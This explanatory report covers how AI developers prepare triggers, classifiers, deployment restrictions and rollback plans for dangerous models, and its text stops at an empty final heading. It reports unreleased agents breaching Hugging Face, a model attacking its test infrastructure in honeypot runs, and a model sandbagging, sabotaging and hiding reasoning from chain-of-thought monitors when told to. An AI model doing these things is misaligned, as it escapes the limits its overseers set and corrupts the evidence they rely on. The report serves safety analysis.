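# Safety measures, tests and rollback plans that AI companies prepare before a warning sign appears

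## What it means to have a safety measure ready

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Such a company sometimes finds a warning sign, which is evidence from a test result, an observed behaviour or an incident that one of its models may be more dangerous than the current safeguards were designed for. A prepared measure is a safeguard, restriction, test or procedure that the company works out in advance and holds until the conditions of a trigger are met. A trigger is a rule, also written in advance, that specifies which evidence leads to which response.

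### From training to release

A company's options for responding to a warning sign depend partly on how far the model's development has progressed. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The first phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors. In a second phase, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

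Internal deployment usually comes next, in which the developer's own staff use the model for their work, before or without any public release. When they release a model, most frontier developers offer access through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on machines they control, while some publish the weights for anyone to download.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a similar sequence, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, the model needs access to more systems, so the company has to rely more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls around it. A measure that suits one stage may be useless at another. For example, a filter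 on customers' prompts doesn't protect against a model that breaks out of its test environment before release.

### Evaluations and the if-then commitment

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular kind of dangerous work, such as helping with a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base release decisions partly on such tests, but that the tests vary a good deal in quality and that models increasingly detect some of them and behave differently. Even a sound result does not determine what the developer must do about it.

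An if-then commitment is an attempt to decide what to do about a test result before it comes in. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay work until they are.

Karnofsky's main example concerns advice on weapons. The "if" is that a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be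 highly unlikely to get them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

A company cannot run the ideal test of whether a model has reached this point, which would be to give the model to determined novices, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen are closer to practical, but slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than advising a real weapon-maker, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score does little to show that the model could help make a weapon. Karnofsky proposed that the "then" take effect when tests put a model near the dangerous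 capability, without waiting until the model clearly has it. The gap between those two levels is the buffer.

Writing the rule early makes sense if dangerous capabilities can appear quickly while the main safeguards take a long time to develop. Sceptics also have little reason to object, because someone who doubts that the capability will ever arrive expects the rule to require little more than running the tests.

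Commitments like these are the core of company safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers describe the dangers they test for, the capability thresholds at which they will need stronger safeguards, and how they will make decisions. When Karnofsky wrote his paper, he could point to only three relatively detailed frameworks. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve in a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

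All twelve company frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Companies also revise their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, including a new major version in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

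### Always on, held in reserve, or improvised

Some safeguards run all the time, whether or not a warning sign has appeared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces a baseline that includes a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, checks on the data customers use to adapt a model, and a channel for reporting dangerous answers.

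A prepared measure is already in place but is not used until it is needed. OpenAI has one that it calls the "Control Room". The system can cut off further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI placed the control in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own shutdown mechanisms.

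An improvised response takes shape after the event. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and another model may have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding other work until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI denied that the changes were solely a response to the breach. Its 2025 framework already required safeguards during development at the Critical level, but the tougher controls came later.

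A measure's category can change over time. A filter that a company holds in reserve becomes an always-on safeguard for a model once the trigger fires, and a shutdown control that engineers build after one incident is a prepared measure for the next.

### Six steps of readiness

A company can have a rule that calls for a safety measure without having one ready to use. The measure may be only promised, or it may have been specified, built, tested, approved or rehearsed. Anthropic's stricter biology classifier is a well-documented example. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic began using this one in May 2025, when it launched its model Claude Opus 4.

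In 2024, Anthropic's public policy already committed the company to "strong misuse prevention measures" for any model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), part of a scale modelled loosely on the American safety levels for biological laboratories. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to that result but could not tell what it would build, or whether anyone knew how to build it. Karnofsky stressed that year that stopping jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get a model to break its own rules, was an open problem. Many safeguards remain at this stage, promised but not specified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. One weakness it identified was a tendency to commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying them in advance.

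A specification has to state what the measure must stop and what would count as evidence that it does. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for models in use has seven criteria. The company must:

- map the threats;
- build several layers of defence;
- show by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently;
- find and fix breaches promptly;
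- monitor the system against evidence it has named beforehand;
- set terms for trusted users who get lighter safeguards;
- cover copies of the model that run on partners' machines.

For the classifier, Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited ones, permissible ones that touch on the threat, and clearly permissible ones. It focused on stopping universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the safeguards and so allow a long series of dangerous answers, rather than on blocking single facts that anyone can look up. But it deliberately did not specify the hours of red-teaming, the testers' level of access or the score that would mean failure.

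To build the classifier, Anthropic generated artificial prompts and answers of each of the three kinds and trained language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through. The classifiers check what goes into Claude and what comes out, in real time. To turn the research version into the production version, the company had to reduce false positives, which are legitimate requests blocked by mistake, and accept some extra computation. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. A classifier at this step runs, but that is little evidence that it can stop someone determined to get around it.

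Anthropic tested its classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that did not require them. With HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, it invited outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. This bounty and other red-teaming turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes. Using an existing model is a sensible way to try out a measure before it is required, but the results depend partly on that model, and the bounty programme did not move to Opus 4 until its launch.

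Approval means that somebody with the authority orders the measure into use, or settles beforehand when that will happen. Anthropic made the main decision early, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. The company resolved to put its next most advanced model under stricter protection even if it had not yet established the need. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model required ASL-3 safeguards, and by then it had them ready. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 under additional safeguards because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Even after a measure is approved, the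 people involved may not be able to carry out the plan as fast as it assumes.

Only a drill or a real emergency can show whether a safety measure is ready. A drill for a classifier might start with a new jailbreak on a Friday evening and end when the repaired classifier is running everywhere the model runs. Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against new jailbreaks within "days to weeks", depending on the severity. Its confidence came from research into rapid repair, and at launch it was still relying on a new bounty to provide data on how quickly it could patch in practice. The earlier bounty, held before launch, was the closest thing to a drill because it involved real attackers and real fixes, but it tested the technique more than the chain of command.

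### The parts of a complete plan

A measure that has passed all six steps still needs a plan that includes a trigger, the measure itself, a test, a person with authority and a way to roll the measure back. The classifier's trigger was cautious by design. Under the policy described in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the stricter standard applies when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. The test has two parts. Evaluations of the model inform the decision to act, and red-teaming of the classifier shows whether acting will help.

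Who has the authority to act is often the hardest part to find in the published documents. Stelling and colleagues judged that the frameworks they read were unclear about who has the final decision or a veto. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly judged that the fuller frameworks five leading companies had published by then still sometimes lacked clear decision authority. If nobody knows who may give the order, a finished safeguard can sit unused while managers look for someone to approve it.

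A rollback plan is the procedure for lifting a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, or for returning to an earlier version when a change goes wrong. It makes early action easier to defend, because a company that adds safeguards based on incomplete evidence will sometimes be mistaken. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still evaluating the model, and reserved the right to remove or adjust them if the model proved to be below the threshold.

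## Warning signs and the rules that turn them into action

Companies use three kinds of trigger. A capability trigger fires when tests show that a model has reached a stated level of ability. A behaviour trigger fires when a model does something dangerous in a test or in real use. A failure-to-rule-out trigger fires when the company cannot show that a danger is absent.

### Capability thresholds

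Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its safety framework, contains a typical capability threshold. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because the threshold concerns what a model can do, Anthropic can act before anyone has misused the model. But applying the threshold is difficult because somebody has to turn "significantly help" into a test.

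That is harder still for the automation of AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), models cross this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Double that pace would mean roughly an 81-fold gain in a year.

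Anthropic decided in July that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically while progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace the same. Its reason was that the steady trend might simply continue. This is reasonable for a rule meant to catch runaway acceleration, but AI could be doing a large share of the research without setting off the trigger. Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April, and it acknowledges that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

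### Observed behaviour and incidents

A behaviour trigger responds to what a model does, rather than to an estimate of what it could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one that works on single actions. Classifiers check the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action before the work continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends. An incident can lead to a much larger response, as when OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

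Behaviour in an artificial test is harder to interpret. After that incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation its agents had been running and turned them into "honeypot" tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave. The model could work on its assigned task or attack the security infrastructure around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, attacked the infrastructure in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

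It is unclear how OpenAI should have responded to a figure of 56 percent for a model that customers were using. The testers had switched off the production safeguards and told the model to develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. OpenAI therefore cautions that the figure does not describe normal use, and it believes the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But the figure indicates what the model might attempt if those safeguards failed. A usable behaviour trigger would need to specify the conditions as well as the act. For example, one attempt on a real outside system might be enough to suspend a model, while attempts in a test without safeguards might lead to more monitoring.

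Behaviour triggers also fire late, since the model must first do something wrong. This delay is acceptable when early failures are small and reversible, but with a stolen model or a working biological weapon, the harm itself may be the first observable sign.

### Failure to rule a danger out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely accessible techniques. The company had to:

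- map the most likely and most serious threats, and argue that it had not left out a substantial one;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get useful results from it;
- forecast informally how far further training and better techniques would raise the scores before the next round of tests.

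If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company expected that there might be a "substantial period" in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the danger either. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on this basis.

This kind of trigger works poorly when nobody can convincingly show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It then fires for every new model, and the company must either protect them all or accept weaker proof. For research automation, Anthropic used a simpler test. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company treated that as sufficient evidence that the model could not do a researcher's whole job. Once a model can complete such tasks, the company has to test for the full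 capability. The trigger also covers only the dangers the company has listed, so it misses any that nobody has thought of.

### Buffers and early-warning tests

Developers test at intervals, so a model might cross a threshold between tests. A buffer is supposed to prevent this. Google DeepMind (2024) proposed creating one by running "early warning evaluations" often enough to alert developers before a model reaches the threshold.

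Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Below each level is an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. An alert threshold need not be a test score, and can also draw on expert assessments and other information.

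When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with internal and external experts as needed. This analysis informs a response plan, which will usually centre on mitigations such as better protection of the weights, further safety training or monitoring. But if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

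The company needs some freedom to change alert thresholds, because one set too low will flag harmless models. But it could also use that freedom to reset an inconvenient one. The framework also lets Google DeepMind wait until a model reaches the critical level before choosing specific mitigations. An alert therefore guarantees an analysis, but not necessarily the use of a prepared measure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent critique, welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks at lower levels of ability, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

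In 2025, OpenAI dropped its two lower levels, "Low" and "Medium", and kept only "High" and "Critical". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that the lower levels did not restrict much, since every decent model was at least Medium by then, but still values them as a scale for rating each model's danger. With only two levels, a model can more easily become considerably more dangerous without its level changing.

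### How often Anthropic retests

Anthropic originally required a sixfold buffer, but dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a confident figure. It kept a schedule for retesting, based partly on "effective compute", which converts an improvement in performance into the increase in training compute that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms.

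Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a new comprehensive assessment when effective compute had risen fourfold, as measured on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. It also required one when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, which are ways to get better performance out of a model, had accumulated. A model might therefore need retesting even if Anthropic had not changed it, since people learn to get more out of a model after its release. The company aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

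If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it would quadruple in about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If it quadrupled twice as fast, it would take less than four months, and the compute condition would come first. The time limit was previously three months, but Anthropic found that this forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods.

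Version 3.4 replaces this schedule with Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish.

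The new schedule fixes the timing but gives no number to define "significantly". Version 2.2 required stronger safeguards for a model that Anthropic could not clear, whereas version 3.4 requires the company to publish its evidence and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as its existing ASL-3 protections, but presents the wider set of safeguards as recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

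### How many false alarms to accept

A cautious trigger will sometimes restrict a model that was safe. To work out when that is worth it, let K be the cost of the restriction, L the loss if the danger is real and the company does nothing, f the fraction of that loss that the restriction averts, and p the probability that the danger is real. The company pays K either way. The restriction averts an expected loss of p × f × L, so acting is worthwhile when

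p > K / (f × L).

If K is 1, L is 50 and f is 0.5, the company should act when the probability exceeds 1/25, or 4 percent.

Suppose a company receives 100 warnings, each with a 4 percent chance of being real, and imposes a restriction in response to each one. It loses 1 unit of value per restriction, and each response to a real warning prevents a loss of 25 units. On average, four warnings are real, so the company loses 100 units and prevents a loss of 100. It breaks even although 96 of the restrictions are unnecessary. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is too sensitive.

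Some of K is easy to estimate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. Interrupted work and customers lost to competitors are harder to estimate. L is even harder to estimate, and much of it would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only a tenth of L in this example would wait until the probability reached 40 percent.

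Uncertainty about L usually lowers the threshold. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that L is 10, a 50 percent chance that it is 50 and a 25 percent chance that it is 250. The expected benefit of acting depends on the average loss, which is 90, so the correct threshold is about 2.2 percent. If the company knew L, it would act at 20, 4 or 0.8 percent respectively. Averaging those three thresholds gives 7.2 percent, which would wrongly make uncertainty look like a reason to wait.

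An unlikely catastrophe can dominate the calculation. If L is 50 with 99 percent probability and 10,000 with 1 percent probability, the average loss is about 150, two-thirds of it from the unlikely case, and the threshold falls to 1.3 percent. Two people who agree about a test result can therefore still disagree about what to do, because they have different views of a scenario with almost no data.

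The threshold can also rise if the restriction works poorly against the worst dangers, for instance because a highly capable attacker can get around it. In the earlier example with possible losses of 10, 50 and 250, if f is only 0.1 in the worst case and 0.5 in the others, the average of f × L falls from 45 to 20 and the threshold rises to 5 percent.

Cheaper measures are worth starting sooner. Extra monitoring that costs 0.1 and averts 30 percent of a loss of 50 is worthwhile once the probability of that loss exceeds about 0.7 percent. Moving from monitoring to the full restriction costs another 0.9 and averts another 20 percent of the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 9 percent. This is a good reason to set several triggers at different levels, each with its own measure, rather than a single trigger that leads straight to the most disruptive one.

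The value of p depends on the quality of the test. Suppose that 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 dangerous and 196 safe ones, so a flagged model has an 8.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If the threshold is 4 percent, this is high enough that the company should act. If the test instead flags 60 percent of the safe models, the chance falls to 3 percent, and a flag is no longer enough by itself to justify acting.

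### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI began responding to Astra before it was sure that the model had crossed a threshold. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

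A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The doubt was enough for OpenAI to restrict its own work. It began introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and set up monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) and alert a security team that can interrupt dangerous activity.

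By 1 September OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary account full control.

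These are serious results, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system as examples. OpenAI made the designation by judging all the evidence, with no published score that a model had to reach. It had avoided the worst consequence of this vagueness by restricting its internal work 25 days earlier, on the basis of doubt alone.

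OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a wider programme for defensive security work, Daybreak Blue, planned to follow. The designation led to delays, stronger safeguards and limits on who could use the most dangerous abilities, but it did not prevent a general release. OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the company needed. A trigger in such a framework can specify when safeguards are necessary without specifying how good they must be.

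### What blunts a trigger

A dangerous model can look safe if testers fail to elicit its best performance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required tests on models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with extra tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

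The choice of which version of a model to test matters a great deal. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so testing only Astra's ordinary version for cyber skills would measure its refusals more than its abilities. OpenAI ran its published exploit tests with the more permissive access it gives to Daybreak Blue users.

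A test can also become too easy. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. After a perfect score, the test cannot measure how much more the model can do or distinguish it from a stronger successor. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, which occurs when a model sees a test's answers during training.

The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. The new version again showed a difference between the models, but with only 20 items, each one is worth five percentage points. Its answers are also public now, so future models may learn them in training. Developers who want to rely on such tests have to keep making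 new ones.

The last problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) provides newer evidence about the abilities that would make this behaviour dangerous. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there.

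OpenAI found these abilities largely by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, and its other tests suggest that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. So there is good evidence that Astra can hide its capabilities, but little that it does so unprompted. Even so, the ability alone weakens a failure-to-rule-out trigger. A high score on a dangerous task still shows that a model has the skill, but a low score could mean that it lacks the skill or that it held back. Astra's clean record in the honeypot tests is also ambiguous, because the model could have behaved as it normally does or recognised that it was being tested.

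Some frameworks have begun to account for this. Google DeepMind now has a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Anthropic recommends that once AI systems can automate research, developers consider the possibility that the systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety.

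### A trigger based on prediction

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a capability trigger based on perplexity and other measurements rather than a list of dangerous tasks. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on limits for these measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and lower is better. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

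A week later OpenAI built on the idea in its own proposal for industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants the first threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The loss of visibility that OpenAI measured in Astra would then be relevant to whether a developer may build a more capable model. OpenAI also argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind rivals, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September.

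Perplexity is useful as a trigger partly because developers can measure it during training, before they have worked out which dangerous tasks to test. It is also probably harder for a model to sandbag than a test that relies on its answers, because it is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to existing text. But Mint's *Explained* describes several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and a given perplexity does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability. Perplexity also does not reflect the large gains that come from letting a model reason at length before it answers. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model that became dangerous through later training, which is why the proposal includes other measurements.

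Perplexity also has a floor, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger leaps in ability as models approach it. Suppose the floor were 1.00 on the logarithmic scale that developers use during training. An improvement from 1.10 to 1.05 would lower the reading by less than 5 percent but remove half of the avoidable error. Limits set at equal intervals would then become less cautious as models improved, so developers would need to space them more closely.

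## The measures that can be held in reserve

When a trigger fires for a model that customers already use, the developer can impose a deployment correction, which is any restriction on that model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these restrictions into five groups: limits on who can use the model, how often they can use it, which capabilities or features it has, and what it can be used for, plus full shutdown. A developer can combine them, but only if it controls access to the model. Most of them are impossible to enforce once the weights are public.

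### Restrictions on a model in use

To block dangerous users, a developer needs identity checks and logs that connect suspicious requests to accounts. Paying customers are relatively easy to identify. People who use the model through another company's app are harder to identify, because the developer may see only the app's account. In that case, the developer depends on the other company to check its users and share the data.

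The opposite approach is an allowlist, which keeps the model available to approved users and cuts off or restricts everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate it with an invented company that raises its limit on prompts per hour. The change makes autonomous agents far more useful, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers already on an exempt list, such as emergency services and energy firms. Staff have to contact other safety-critical customers to discuss alternatives, which takes time in an emergency. The company therefore has to draw up the list beforehand and keep it current.

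A cap on prompts slows large-scale misuse. Developers can also cap the number of users, the number of applications that customers build on a model, or the number of calls the model makes to other software. These limits work best if the developer can count usage per person. If an attack takes 2,000 prompts and each account is limited to 100 an hour, someone with one account needs 20 hours, but someone with 20 accounts can finish in an hour. A cap also helps little if a single answer is enough to do harm.

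Each feature that might be restricted needs its own switch, so that engineers can, for example, turn off fine-tuning without taking the whole model offline. They can also shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once), reset long sessions, filter answers, or stop a model from setting itself new sub-goals. The developer has to train an answer filter in advance, and it has to act automatically because a human reviewer would often step in only after the user had read the answer.

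O'Brien and colleagues also list removing a dangerous capability through further training, but this is a poor choice for an emergency. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, people may be able to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a small dataset. The model may also work it out again from related information. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, but that doesn't help with a model they have already trained.

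A developer can limit how a model is used by forbidding high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, or by cutting off the model's access to tools such as a web browser. It can enforce a ban on an application only if it knows what its customers are building. Tool limits are easier to enforce when the connections run through the developer's own systems. The developer can also offer narrower versions of a model for particular jobs, but it has to make and test them beforehand.

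A shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying it. A shutdown may break customers' products, so the developer needs a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and contracts that allow the interruption. In another invented case, a company considers exempting the customers on its allowlist from a shutdown but decides to cut them off too, because attackers with a leaked rival model might break into their accounts. A company that plans to rely on an allowlist also has to consider how secure those accounts are.

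A combination of measures can do less damage than a shutdown. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues suggest calling an emergency meeting, restricting the model to safety-critical users, and moving everyone else to the previous generation until the company has fixed the problem. Their cases are thought experiments, so they don't show how fast a real company could do this. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues expected leading companies to already have some of the necessary tools, but did not know whether these would be enough for a range of potential catastrophes.

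### Restrictions during training and internal use

The five groups don't cover models that outsiders can't use yet. For example, blocking customers would have made no difference when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

One option at this stage is to pause training. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company had to compare a model in training with any model that already required the ASL-3 Security Standard, the half of ASL-3 that protects weights from theft. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic had to pause training until the company met the standard. It did not have to finish the safeguards against misuse by customers before resuming, which makes sense because a model in training has no customers yet. To stop in time, a company has to measure capabilities during training and prepare its staff for an interruption. Anthropic promised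 to tell its teams that such pauses were possible.

Other measures make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to them, restricts which software can run on staff devices, and limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are so large. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which would give the security team much longer to notice and cut the connection. A company has to know what data normally leaves its systems, and why, to set a limit this low without disrupting ordinary work. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary.

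Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers models that might misbehave while they do the company's own work. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. It also recommends that developers divide up their internal systems and review code, so that a model has fewer opportunities for sabotage. Engineers can probably tighten a model's permissions within hours if the systems are already separate, but they can't recover logs that the company didn't keep.

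### Interim measures

A company may need a safeguard before it has finished building it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for this with interim measures, which had to provide the same level of assurance as the full ASL-3 standard but be faster or simpler to introduce. Anthropic's examples were blocking a model's answers, switching to a less capable model for one subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. To secure the weights, the company could move them to an isolated network used for nothing else.

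A simpler measure can be as safe as the full one if it blocks more legitimate work. For example, it is easier to refuse every question about viruses than to tell dangerous ones from a student's homework questions. Anthropic promised to choose whichever adequate measure changed its customers' experience least. Even a crude measure takes preparation. To send biology questions to an older model, a company needs a system that recognises them and must keep the older model running.

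Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve an interim measure, but they had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

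Version 3.4 has no provision for interim measures and lacks the earlier promise to develop internal procedures for emergencies such as a severe jailbreak or a security incident involving the weights. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that can automate AI research. It will delay if it has a significant lead but can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing" but does not promise to. Anthropic can still use interim measures, and may have internal plans for them, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a written commitment to do so.

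### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

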